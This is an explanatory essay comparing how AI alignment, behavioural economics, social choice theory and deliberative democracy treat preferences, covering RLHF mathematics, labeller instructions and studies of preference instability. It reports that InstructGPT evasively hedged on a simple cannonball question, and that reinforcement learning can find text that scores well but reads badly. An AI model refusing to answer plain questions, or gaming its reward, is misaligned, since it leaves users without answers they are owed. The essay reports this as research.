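# Preferences as an alignment target: how AI alignment, behavioural economics, social choice theory and deliberative democracy define them

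## What a preference is, and how four fields use the word

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions, often report that "people prefer answer A to answer B". Usually, annotators have read two answers that a language model gave to the same question and marked the better one. Engineers then use these marks to train the model, most often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to produce output that people would be likely to mark as better. Behavioural economists, social choice theorists and deliberative democrats also work with preferences, but each group would interpret "people prefer answer A to answer B" differently.

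Suppose that 60 of 100 people choose A over B. All four fields would accept the count but interpret it differently. An alignment engineer would treat it as a measurement showing that A has more of whatever the model ought to produce. A behavioural economist, who studies how people actually choose, would ask whether 60 would still choose A if the answers were in the other order, because people often form a preference only when somebody asks for one. A social choice theorist studies rules, including voting rules, that turn many people's rankings into one. She would treat "people prefer A" as the output of majority rule and point out that 40 people prefer B. A deliberative democrat would ask whether the 100 had heard one another's reasons before answering, because in this view a collective decision draws its authority from public reasoning among the people it binds.

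### The preference relation

All four fields start from much the same formal definition. A preference relation is one person's ranking of options, made up of comparisons of the form "x is at least as good as y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes such a ranking from a statement of fact, because the ranking is an evaluation, and from the claim that x is simply better than y, because the ranking belongs to a particular person. A person strictly prefers x to y if she ranks x at least as good as y but not y at least as good as x. She is indifferent between them if she ranks each at least as good as the other.

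Most theories add two conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if she ranks x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, she also ranks x at least as good as z.

Real people violate both. Someone may not have ranked two options because she hasn't thought about them yet. Reflection can fix that, but there may be other pairs she can't rank however long she thinks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who can stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may find neither option better without being indifferent. An indifferent person would switch for a small bonus, but another hundred dollars a year would hardly settle this choice.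 A rating form with two buttons hides such gaps in people's preferences because the annotator has to pick one option.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any trade she considers an improvement. She starts with A. A dealer trades her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, charging ten cents each time. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will keep paying at every round, however much she has already lost.

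One counterexample to transitivity is a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who dislikes sugar is indifferent between each cup and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. It would be harsh to call her irrational because she can't taste a single grain. Economists still tend to treat transitivity as a requirement of rationality, but it poorly describes how people compare things that differ only slightly.

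### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function turns a consistent ranking into numbers. It gives a higher number to the option a person prefers, and equal numbers to options she is indifferent between. Suppose a tax question has three answers: A is correct and complete, B is correct but leaves out a step, and C is wrong. Ana prefers A to B and B to C. For a finite list, we can score each option by counting the options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. A gets 3, B gets 2 and C gets 1. Completeness ensures that the ranking covers every pair, and transitivity ensures that a preferred option always gets the higher count. For some infinite sets of options, a utility function exists only if the ranking meets a further condition.

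These numbers are ordinal utility, which records only the order of options. The numbers 100, 2 and 1 would represent Ana's ranking equally well, so the gap between the numbers for A and B doesn't measure how strongly she prefers one to the other.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) measured the gaps using preferences over gambles with known chances. The LessWrong entry *VNM Theorem* lists their four axioms. Completeness and transitivity now apply to gambles as well as outcomes. Continuity requires that if Ana prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is as good to her as B for certain. Independence requires that if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing each with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change that preference.

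Suppose Ana is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, B has a utility of 0.8 for her, so the step from C to B is four times as large as the step from B to A. Ben ranks the answers in the same order, but a partial answer is of little use to him. He is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 10% chance of A and a 90% chance of C, so B has a utility of 0.1 for him.

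Independence lets these numbers predict other choices, because we can replace B, wherever it appears, with the gamble the person finds equally good. Ana and Ben have identical ordinal utilities, but they would choose differently between an even chance of B or C and a gamble with a 30% chance of A and a 70% chance of C. For Ana, the first is as good as a 40% chance of A (half of 0.8), with C otherwise, so she takes it. For Ben, it is only as good as a 5% chance of A, with C otherwise, so he takes the second.

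This is cardinal utility, which also records how much better one option is than another. Its zero point and unit can still be chosen freely. Ana's 1, 0.8 and 0 could become 60, 50 and 10, and the lower step would remain four times the upper one. Squaring the numbers gives 1, 0.64 and 0, which keeps the order but wrongly predicts that she would prefer the 80% gamble to B. Because the zero and unit are chosen separately for each person, the axioms alone give no basis for comparing Ana's 0.8 with Ben's 0.1. Differences between scores are also meaningful in a reward model, the function that RLHF fits to annotators' marks, but engineers derive those scores from how often people choose one output over another, without any gambles.

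### A pattern of choice or a state of mind

Nobody can see Ana's ranking, and economists have changed their minds about what lies behind it. Hands tells the history in *The Road to Rationalization*. The economists who founded the modern theory in the 1870s took utility to be felt pleasure and pain. In the 1930s and 1940s, their successors dropped the feelings and the magnitudes and kept only the order of a person's preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further, hoping to free the theory of consumer behaviour "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept" (quoted by the economist Alan Isaac), but by 1947 he allowed that his approach and the utility approach could complement each other.

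A revealed preference is inferred from what a person chooses. In the simplest version, x counts as at least as good as y for a person if she chooses x from some set that also contains y. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, the older theory begins with preference and derives choice from it, whereas revealed preference theory begins with choice and treats the ranking as a formal representation of it. The choices then have to be consistent. Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if a person chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y and rejects x from another set that contains both.

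A polite guest can break the axiom without being confused. When her host offers her a bowl holding only an apple, she takes nothing. When the bowl also holds an orange, she takes the apple. Her choices make sense if she doesn't like to take the last piece of fruit, but the choices alone don't reveal that reason.

Philosophers still disagree about whether preferences are anything more than such patterns. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) distinguish behaviourists, who hold that talk of preferences only redescribes what people do, from mentalists, who hold that preferences are real but unobserved, as electrons are. Dietrich and List side with the mentalists. So does the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who argues mainly that we can't infer a person's preference from her choice without knowing what she believed. For example, an annotator who marks answer A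 because she takes its invented citation for a real one has not shown that she likes invented citations. Mentalists add that people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which lottery prize they win.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, thinks the argument from belief proves less than its supporters believe. Economists may have to describe the options as the chooser sees them, but a preference can still be a pattern in choices among options described that way. That is a reasonable position for someone who wants to predict demand without explaining its causes. It is less useful to alignment researchers. A pattern is enough to predict which answer annotators will mark, but inferring what people value from those marks requires an argument about what caused them.

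*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF's use of preferences as a substitute for values to revealed preference theory. That theory fits annotation only loosely, because a shopper who buys bread gives up money and takes the bread home, while an annotator usually has no use for the answer she marks. Her mark is closer to a survey reply, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one can read such a reply either as behaviour or as a report on the respondent's own mind.

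### Good for me, good overall, good of its kind

A preference ordering can represent different things, and Sen (1977) complained in *Rational Fools* that economists ignored this. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he says they used a single ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her idea of what should be done, and describe her actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions, he concluded, "must be a bit of a fool". Hausman disagrees about the remedy and wants economists to keep one concept, a total ranking based on everything the person finds relevant to the choice, including her own advantage. Both views are workable in economics, but Sen's is the safer guide for AI training because one rating form can collect answers about any of these things and the data file will look the same.

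Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of preference. A welfare preference is about what is good for oneself, leaving aside the good of others. An all-things-considered preference reflects everything the person cares about, including moral and social concerns. An elicited preference is any answer collected by asking someone to compare, rate or rank options, whatever the reason for the answer. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. This is good evidence about the users' welfare preferences, but weak evidence about whether they think such a model should exist, given the law and the effect on writers.

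Many annotators' labels express neither kind of preference. An annotator who decides which reply is more helpful, or follows the instructions more closely, is judging how good each reply is of its kind. She can pick the better motorbike repair guide without owning a motorbike, and the more convincing of two phishing emails while hoping that nobody sends either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the labels in RLHF are typically judgments of this sort, which makes them evidence about a standard, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, more than about what anyone wants. That seems right for annotators who work from written criteria, but a user who rates a reply to her own question comes closer to expressing a welfare preference.

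The difference affects how to interpret a disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. The two may choose different replies even though they have the same values, and a clearer question would resolve the disagreement.

### The four fields side by side

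The table gives the usual position in each field. Its first row is based on the assumptions that Ghafouri and colleagues find in standard RLHF: each annotator has a preference about the output, the task captures it, and combining the annotators' responses recovers the true signal.

| Field | Whose preference | Over what | What counts as evidence | Assumed stable? | What it is supposed to justify |
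|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Annotators, standing in for users or the public | Outputs of a model, usually two replies to one prompt | A mark or a rating | Yes | Training the model towards the preferred output, and calling the result aligned |
| Behavioural economics | An individual chooser or respondent | Goods, gambles and other options, under a particular description | Choices and answers, compared across wordings, orders and occasions | Often not | Explanations of choice, and judgments about when a choice serves the chooser |
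| Social choice theory | Every member of a group | A fixed set of mutually exclusive alternatives | A ranking or ballot, taken as given | Yes, while the rule combines the rankings | A collective ranking or decision |
| Deliberative democracy | Citizens who face a common decision | Policies, together with the reasons for them | Considered preferences: views held after hearing and weighing other people's reasons | No, since reasons ought to be able to change them | The legitimacy of a collective decision |

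Some researchers disagree with the table, and every row is disputed. In AI research, Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many annotation responses are preferences at all, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align a system with standards that suit its social role. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) rejects the "yes" under stability because people form their preferences partly through interaction with the system. Some researchers who study how choices change over time hold that the change is superficial and that the underlying preferences are steady. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that behavioural welfare economists separate observed choice from the conditions under which a choice benefits the chooser. They therefore cannot give every choice equal weight as evidence.

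Sen did much of his work in social choice theory. The field's most famous result, Arrow's theorem, concerns what a rule can do when its only inputs are individual rankings. Sen's complaint about the single ordering applies to those rankings as much as to consumer theory. Deliberative democrats differ over how far reasons should change people's preferences. Some leave room for self-interest and fair bargaining, and expect many disagreements to remain after discussion.

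## How AI training turns comparisons into a reward

InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained from its language model GPT-3, shows the steps of RLHF most clearly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes both the mathematics and the annotators' working conditions. InstructGPT is no longer current, but later methods keep much of the same outline.

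### From two answers to a trained model

To get a reasonable starting model, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts, some written by the contractors and some from OpenAI's customers. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs. Each pair went into the dataset as a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one.

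These pairs trained the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives a single number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the scores with the labels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the chance that the annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

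Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the labels as well as possible. For each pair, it tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

When A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if she chose B, so a less expected choice produces a larger loss. In the previous section's example, 60 of 100 people chose A. If training can set the two scores freely, the total loss over their choices is smallest when the predicted chance of choosing A is 60%, which requires A's score to be about 0.41 higher than B's.

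The gap between the two scores depends only on how evenly people split, not on how strongly they feel. If all 100 people preferred A because of a minor spelling mistake in B, training would keep pushing the scores apart, because no finite gap predicts unanimity. If the 60–40 split concerned advice about a dangerous operation, with strong feelings on both sides, the gap would still be 0.41. The formula treats the choices of the 40 people in the minority as noise around a score that everybody shares. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when annotators really disagree, fitting the formula amounts to holding a vote under a rule close to the Borda count.

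The labels also don't determine the level of the scores, because adding 5 to the scores of both A and B changes no prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives a small example in which comparisons recover every difference between scores within a situation, but not their level. A tax answer and a poem that both score 3 are therefore not necessarily equally good.

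In the last step, the language model receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Pursuing the score alone would go wrong, because the labels mostly cover answers that resemble the starting model's. Far from those answers the scores are unreliable, and training can find text that scores well and reads badly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

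objective = average of [ r(x, y) − λ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ]

Here x is the prompt and y the answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If training doubles an answer's probability, the penalty for that answer is λ times log 2, or about 0.69λ.

In the exact best solution to this objective, the final odds of A against B equal the starting odds multiplied by exp(gap/λ). Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often, and the gap is the 0.41 from the 60–40 split. With λ at 1, the trained model chooses A 60% of the time, which matches the annotators. With λ at 0.1, it chooses A 98% of the time, so an engineering setting that no annotator saw leaves the 40 people who preferred B with almost no influence on the output. Halpern and colleagues warn that weak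 penalties can magnify small errors in the learned scores in the same way.

The method worked well enough that others adopted it. Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

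Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs. This training makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting model. The method still uses the Bradley–Terry formula and the same kind of labels, so the same questions about what the labels mean apply.

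### Learning what people want from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning, which is older than training on comparisons, infers a reward that would make observed behaviour optimal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. It is a computational form of revealed preference theory and has a similar weakness, which is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, doubts that anyone can choose among the candidate rewards without controversial assumptions about how rational people are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an extreme case from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), who showed that even favouring simpler explanations cannot rule out that people are trying to get the opposite of what they prefer.

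The usual assumption is noisily rational choice, in which a person chooses option c with probability proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U(c) is its expected utility and β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. Labels alone are therefore not enough to distinguish careful annotators with mild preferences from careless ones with strong preferences. For example, a utility gap of 1 with β = 2 gives the same 88% chance of choosing the better option as a gap of 2 with β = 1.

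Random mistakes of this kind tend to cancel out over many labels, but systematic ones do not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several systematic mistakes that psychologists have documented, including framing effects and loss aversion. If most annotators trust a confident tone too much, more labels will only give a more precise estimate of the reward for sounding confident. The formula also assumes that people have a steady preference beneath the noise, which their unstable ratings often call into question.

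Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote an early paper on inverse reinforcement learning, drew on that field to propose more broadly that machines should pursue what people prefer, start out uncertain what that is, and learn it from them. Suppose an assistant assigns a 60% chance to Ana wanting the cheap flight and a 40% chance to her wanting the fast one. The right flight is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. Booking the cheap flight at once has an expected value of 0.6. Asking her first gets her the right flight, which is worth 0.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the bother. An assistant programmed to book the cheap flight would gain nothing by asking.

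In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell (2016), turned the proposal into a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but at the start only the human knows what it is. They proved that a human who acts as she would alone is not playing the game as well as she could. For example, someone who wants a robot to learn how she likes her kitchen may do better to demonstrate slowly than to tidy up as fast as possible. At first, solving the game took too much computation for all but small problems. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human acts rationally. In their solutions too, the human teaches and the robot interprets her actions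 as teaching.

RLHF developed alongside this work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scales learning from comparisons up to deep neural networks, and describes its method as a case of the cooperative game in which the human can only state preferences. Contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour whose reward is hard to write by hand.

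That system kept some of the uncertainty about people's preferences that Russell proposed. It trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, although this made the results worse on some tasks. InstructGPT's final training step used a single reward model and did not update it. The drift penalty limits the damage from a wrong score, but it depends only on the distance from the starting model. It does not increase when the labels leave people's wishes unclear, and it does not lead the model to ask people what they want.

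### What the labellers were asked

Christiano and colleagues published their instructions to contractors. The general rule was to select the clip "in which better things happen", and a guide to each task explained what "better" meant. For a simulated hopping robot, the first priority was that its centre should move to the right, and height broke ties. For Enduro, a driving game, one set of instructions favoured passing as many cars as possible and another favoured staying level with them. A contractor who followed each set in turn would have chosen opposite clips, although what she enjoyed or wanted had not changed.

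The form also had buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". The system counted a tie as half a choice for each clip. It discarded every "can't tell" answer, so those answers had no effect on the reward.

OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT required more judgment. The company used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, partly by how often they agreed with its researchers. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Researchers wrote detailed instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. The contractors were not the users and couldn't see what an answer was for, so they had to guess from the prompt alone what the user wanted. They put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but OpenAI told them to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

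Ouyang and colleagues suspect that one of these instructions led InstructGPT to hedge on simple questions. They had told contractors to reward humility about what can be known. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many factors to predict the result.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" says that InstructGPT was aligned with a specific group, mostly the labellers and researchers, and not with humanity at large. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and usually only one person labelled each comparison, to save money. There is some evidence that the labels captured more than the tastes of 40 people, because a separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate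 as the original contractors. But OpenAI hired both groups through the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence about people outside that labour market.

The published instructions mostly support the view of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that such labels are judgments against a standard. But the guidelines didn't cover every case, and the contractors then had to rely on their own judgment. They disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, which suggests that they often applied the standard differently. An InstructGPT label is probably best understood as one person's interpretation of somebody else's standard, along with some of her own taste where the standard doesn't cover the case.

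### When a machine supplies the label

This reading helps explain why developers have been able to replace many human labels. In March 2026, Rawat still called RLHF the predominant method for aligning language models, but described several ways of changing who or what does the labelling. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces human labels for harmlessness with a short list of written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers using these principles, and comparisons made by AI train the reward model. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback goes further and uses an off-the-shelf language model to label the pairs. Its developers reported that it matched human labels on summaries and dialogue. Some tasks need no comparisons, because a program can check whether a proof is valid or whether code passes its tests. Comparisons remain useful for qualities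 that are hard to check with a program, such as tact or clarity.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* criticises the trend as "alignment without humans". Some of the papers it reviews justify AI labels by arguing that people are slow, expensive or unreliable sources of information about their own preferences. That reason for leaving people out makes more sense if the annotator's job was to apply a written standard, which a language model may do just as well, than if the purpose was to learn what people want. People still have to write the standard, and Halpern and colleagues point out that this involves combining different people's views, and that someone must use discretion when two principles conflict.

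### Six things "aligned" could mean

Gabriel lists six possible targets for an AI system that serves one person. The table gives his definition of each target, an example, and his objections. In the example, Ana tells an assistant to make her tax bill as small as possible.

| Target | The system does | For Ana, it might | Gabriel's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Report no income | Taking words literally can defeat their purpose, as King Midas found |
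| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Find the lowest legal bill | She may be misinformed, or intend harm |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour suggests she prefers | Skip small deductions, because she never keeps receipts | People choose things that harm them or others, and learn to want less when they have little |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Delay a deduction that will be worth more next year | A well-informed person can still have harmful aims |
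| Interests | What is objectively good for her | Put more of her pay into a pension | Something can be good for her without her having a right to it |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines it | Refuse a legal scheme that shifts the cost to others | Someone must decide which values count, and whose |

Gabriel favours the last of these because moral principles can combine the others, for instance by letting Ana direct the assistant within limits that protect other people. His objections to the others cannot all be met in the same way. Better language understanding narrows the gap between an instruction and an intention, but no amount of data about Ana's choices would establish that they are good for her.

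InstructGPT is hard to place in the table. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned it with the user's inferred intention, which is the second row. Their evidence for that intention came from contractors who had never met the user. The contractors also judged truthfulness and harm, which brings in the last row. The paper usually calls all of this "preferences".

### How researchers use the word

That mixture is common, according to the review of 94 papers in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. The reviewers started with four highly cited papers, including the 2017 paper on comparisons and the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and discarded any that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two reviewers then read each of the remaining 94 papers and answered a fixed list of questions about it.

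The next table gives three of the findings, with the reviewers' agreement on the question behind each. It reports agreement as kappa, which adjusts for chance. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree.

| Finding | Share of papers | Reviewers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
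| Treats values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

The review puts average agreement at around 85%, but agreement on the fifteen questions in its results table averages about 70%. The finding about preferences is the most secure of the three. But the sample consisted of papers that cite the founding work on human feedback, which were likely to use preferences, so the 82% describes that tradition better than it describes alignment research as a whole. The 79% is plausible but less certain, since deciding whether a paper "describes" values takes some interpretation. The 53% deserves little weight, because the reviewers disagreed about half the time over whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing. Many papers may not specify which, and the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require them to, since it has no term for when a person gave her answer.

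## Preferences that form while people answer

The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for how the question is asked. Whether an annotator chooses between two replies or scores each one separately, developers who train a reward model on her answers treat them as measurements of a ranking she already has. If she has one, both methods should show that she prefers the same reply. Around 1970, psychologists found pairs of simple gambles for which people's choices disagreed with their separate evaluations of each gamble.

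### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott used this pair of bets. The safe bet offers 35 chances in 36 of winning $4 and one chance in 36 of losing $1. The long shot offers 11 chances in 36 of winning $16 and 25 chances in 36 of losing $1.50. The two bets pay almost the same on average, $3.86 and $3.85.

Suppose Ana chooses the safe bet over the long shot. When asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $3.80 for the safe one and $5 for the long shot. This implies that she values the safe bet the same as $3.80 and the long shot the same as $5. Since she prefers $5 to $3.80, transitivity requires her to prefer the long shot. Her choice of the safe bet contradicts this, a pattern called a preference reversal.

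Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that most people put a higher price on a long shot even after choosing a safe bet over it. In their first experiment, 173 students chose between paired bets and later priced each bet separately. Of these students, 127 (73%) gave the long shot the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Across three experiments, the researchers varied whether people named a buying or a selling price, and whether they played for real or earned an hourly wage.

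Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people who set a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds and the possible loss. If they adjust too little, a $16 prize raises the price much more than a $4 prize does. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reported that patrons of a Las Vegas casino showed the same reversals as students in a laboratory.

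Grether and Plott expected better experiments to remove the effect. The abstract of *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) describes theirs as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works". They paid some participants a flat fee and let others play for real money. To give people a reason to name honest prices, they drew a random offer after each person had named hers. If the offer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise she played it. Her price then affected whether she sold but not how much she received, so she gained nothing by exaggerating. (Theorists later pointed out that this reasoning relies on the independence axiom.)

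The reversals clearly persisted when real money was at stake. Among people paid a flat fee, about 55% of choices of the safe bet were paired with a higher price for the long shot. Among people playing for real money, the figure was about 70%, though this increase is less meaningful than it looks because they also chose the safe bet less often. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, followed only 11% to 13% of choices of the long shot. Careless mistakes would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided pattern.

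### The same deaths in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that changing only the wording of a question can reverse which option most people choose. They asked students to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

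Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky had introduced in 1979, accounts for this by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In 1992 they fitted a formula to people's choices about money. Here z is the outcome, z₀ is the reference point, and the two numbers are medians across individuals:

v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88 for gains

v(z) = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for losses

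A gain of $100 has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. A loss of $100 has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, or about −129.5. The multiplier of 2.25 expresses loss aversion. Someone with this curve would refuse a coin toss that would win or lose her $100. Leaving aside how she perceives the odds, she would risk losing $100 only if she could win about $251 or more. The exponent makes each further dollar matter less, so a gain of $200 is worth only 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100.

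The same curve reproduces the disease result, although Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to money, not lives. If 600 deaths are the reference point, saving 200 people for certain is worth 106 and the gamble is worth a third of 278, or 93, so the certain option has the higher value. If the reference point is that nobody dies, 400 certain deaths are worth −439 and the gamble is worth −418, so the gamble has the higher value.

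### Was there a preference to find?

Paul Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no complete ranking for a question to reveal, so they construct a preference from whatever the task brings to mind. Asking people to price a gamble draws their attention to the prize, and describing outcomes in terms of deaths makes it hard to accept an option in which some people are certain to die. These constructed preferences therefore depend on the question's wording and context.

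*Constructive Alignment* treats asking people for a preference as an intervention that helps to form it. It cites research showing that people value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If this happens in annotation, an annotator's early judgement on an unfamiliar kind of question could influence their later ones.

A constructed preference still contains some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A that engineers can reasonably train on. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question, so it contains no preference to train on.

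The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, using a survey that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people's answers changed. If their opinions had drifted gradually, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart. On one question, about the government's role in housing and electric power, they matched about equally well. Converse inferred that some people had a firm opinion and the rest were answering more or less at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could make steady opinions look unstable. There is now a similar dispute in AI training.

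After failing to eliminate preference reversals, Plott proposed a more optimistic account, the discovered preference hypothesis (1996). It holds that people respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, but that with practice, feedback and something at stake they find out what they want and choose consistently. Some evidence supports this. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals survived the variations Grether and Plott tried, but that Cox and Grether (1996) reduced them. Cox and Grether had people price the bets in repeated auctions with real money and immediate feedback. But an auction also shows bidders what others will pay, so steadier prices don't prove that each bidder has discovered her own preference.

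Plott's account is more convincing for grocery shopping than for annotation. A shopper who buys coffee she dislikes finds out when she drinks it and can buy another brand next week. An annotator who rates the harmfulness of a request seldom sees it again and never learns whether her rating was good. Even if she has stable preferences, she has little opportunity to discover them.

### The same rater, twice

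Ghafouri and colleagues tested how stable annotators' answers are in two datasets. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies out of 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored requests to an AI system from 0 to 100 for harmfulness. The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

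Both figures include differences that a perfectly stable rater would produce. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. The scores were for the replies, so in the other 71 pairs the person may have liked one reply more. The share also depends heavily on which pairs are counted; it was 55% in a robustness check on a wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers judged one request to be worse. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the annotator had given the higher score to the request the researchers judged worse.

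The three remaining pairs, which the researchers judged to have the same meaning, are better evidence. Of 281 annotator responses to them, 47 (17%) differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which one person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. The researchers took the 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them into four types.

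| Type | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a standard greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection scored 63 and 85 |

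It is hard to think of a preference that would produce the greeting's three scores, but PRISM often showed people several replies side by side, so the scores may partly reflect what else was on the screen. The percentages in the table break down large disagreements by cause. They don't measure how common such disagreements are, because the researchers had already excluded every repeat on which a person more or less agreed with herself. The types depend on the researchers' judgment about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, and then classified every inconsistency on generic content as a non-attitude.

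### What happens to the harm verdicts

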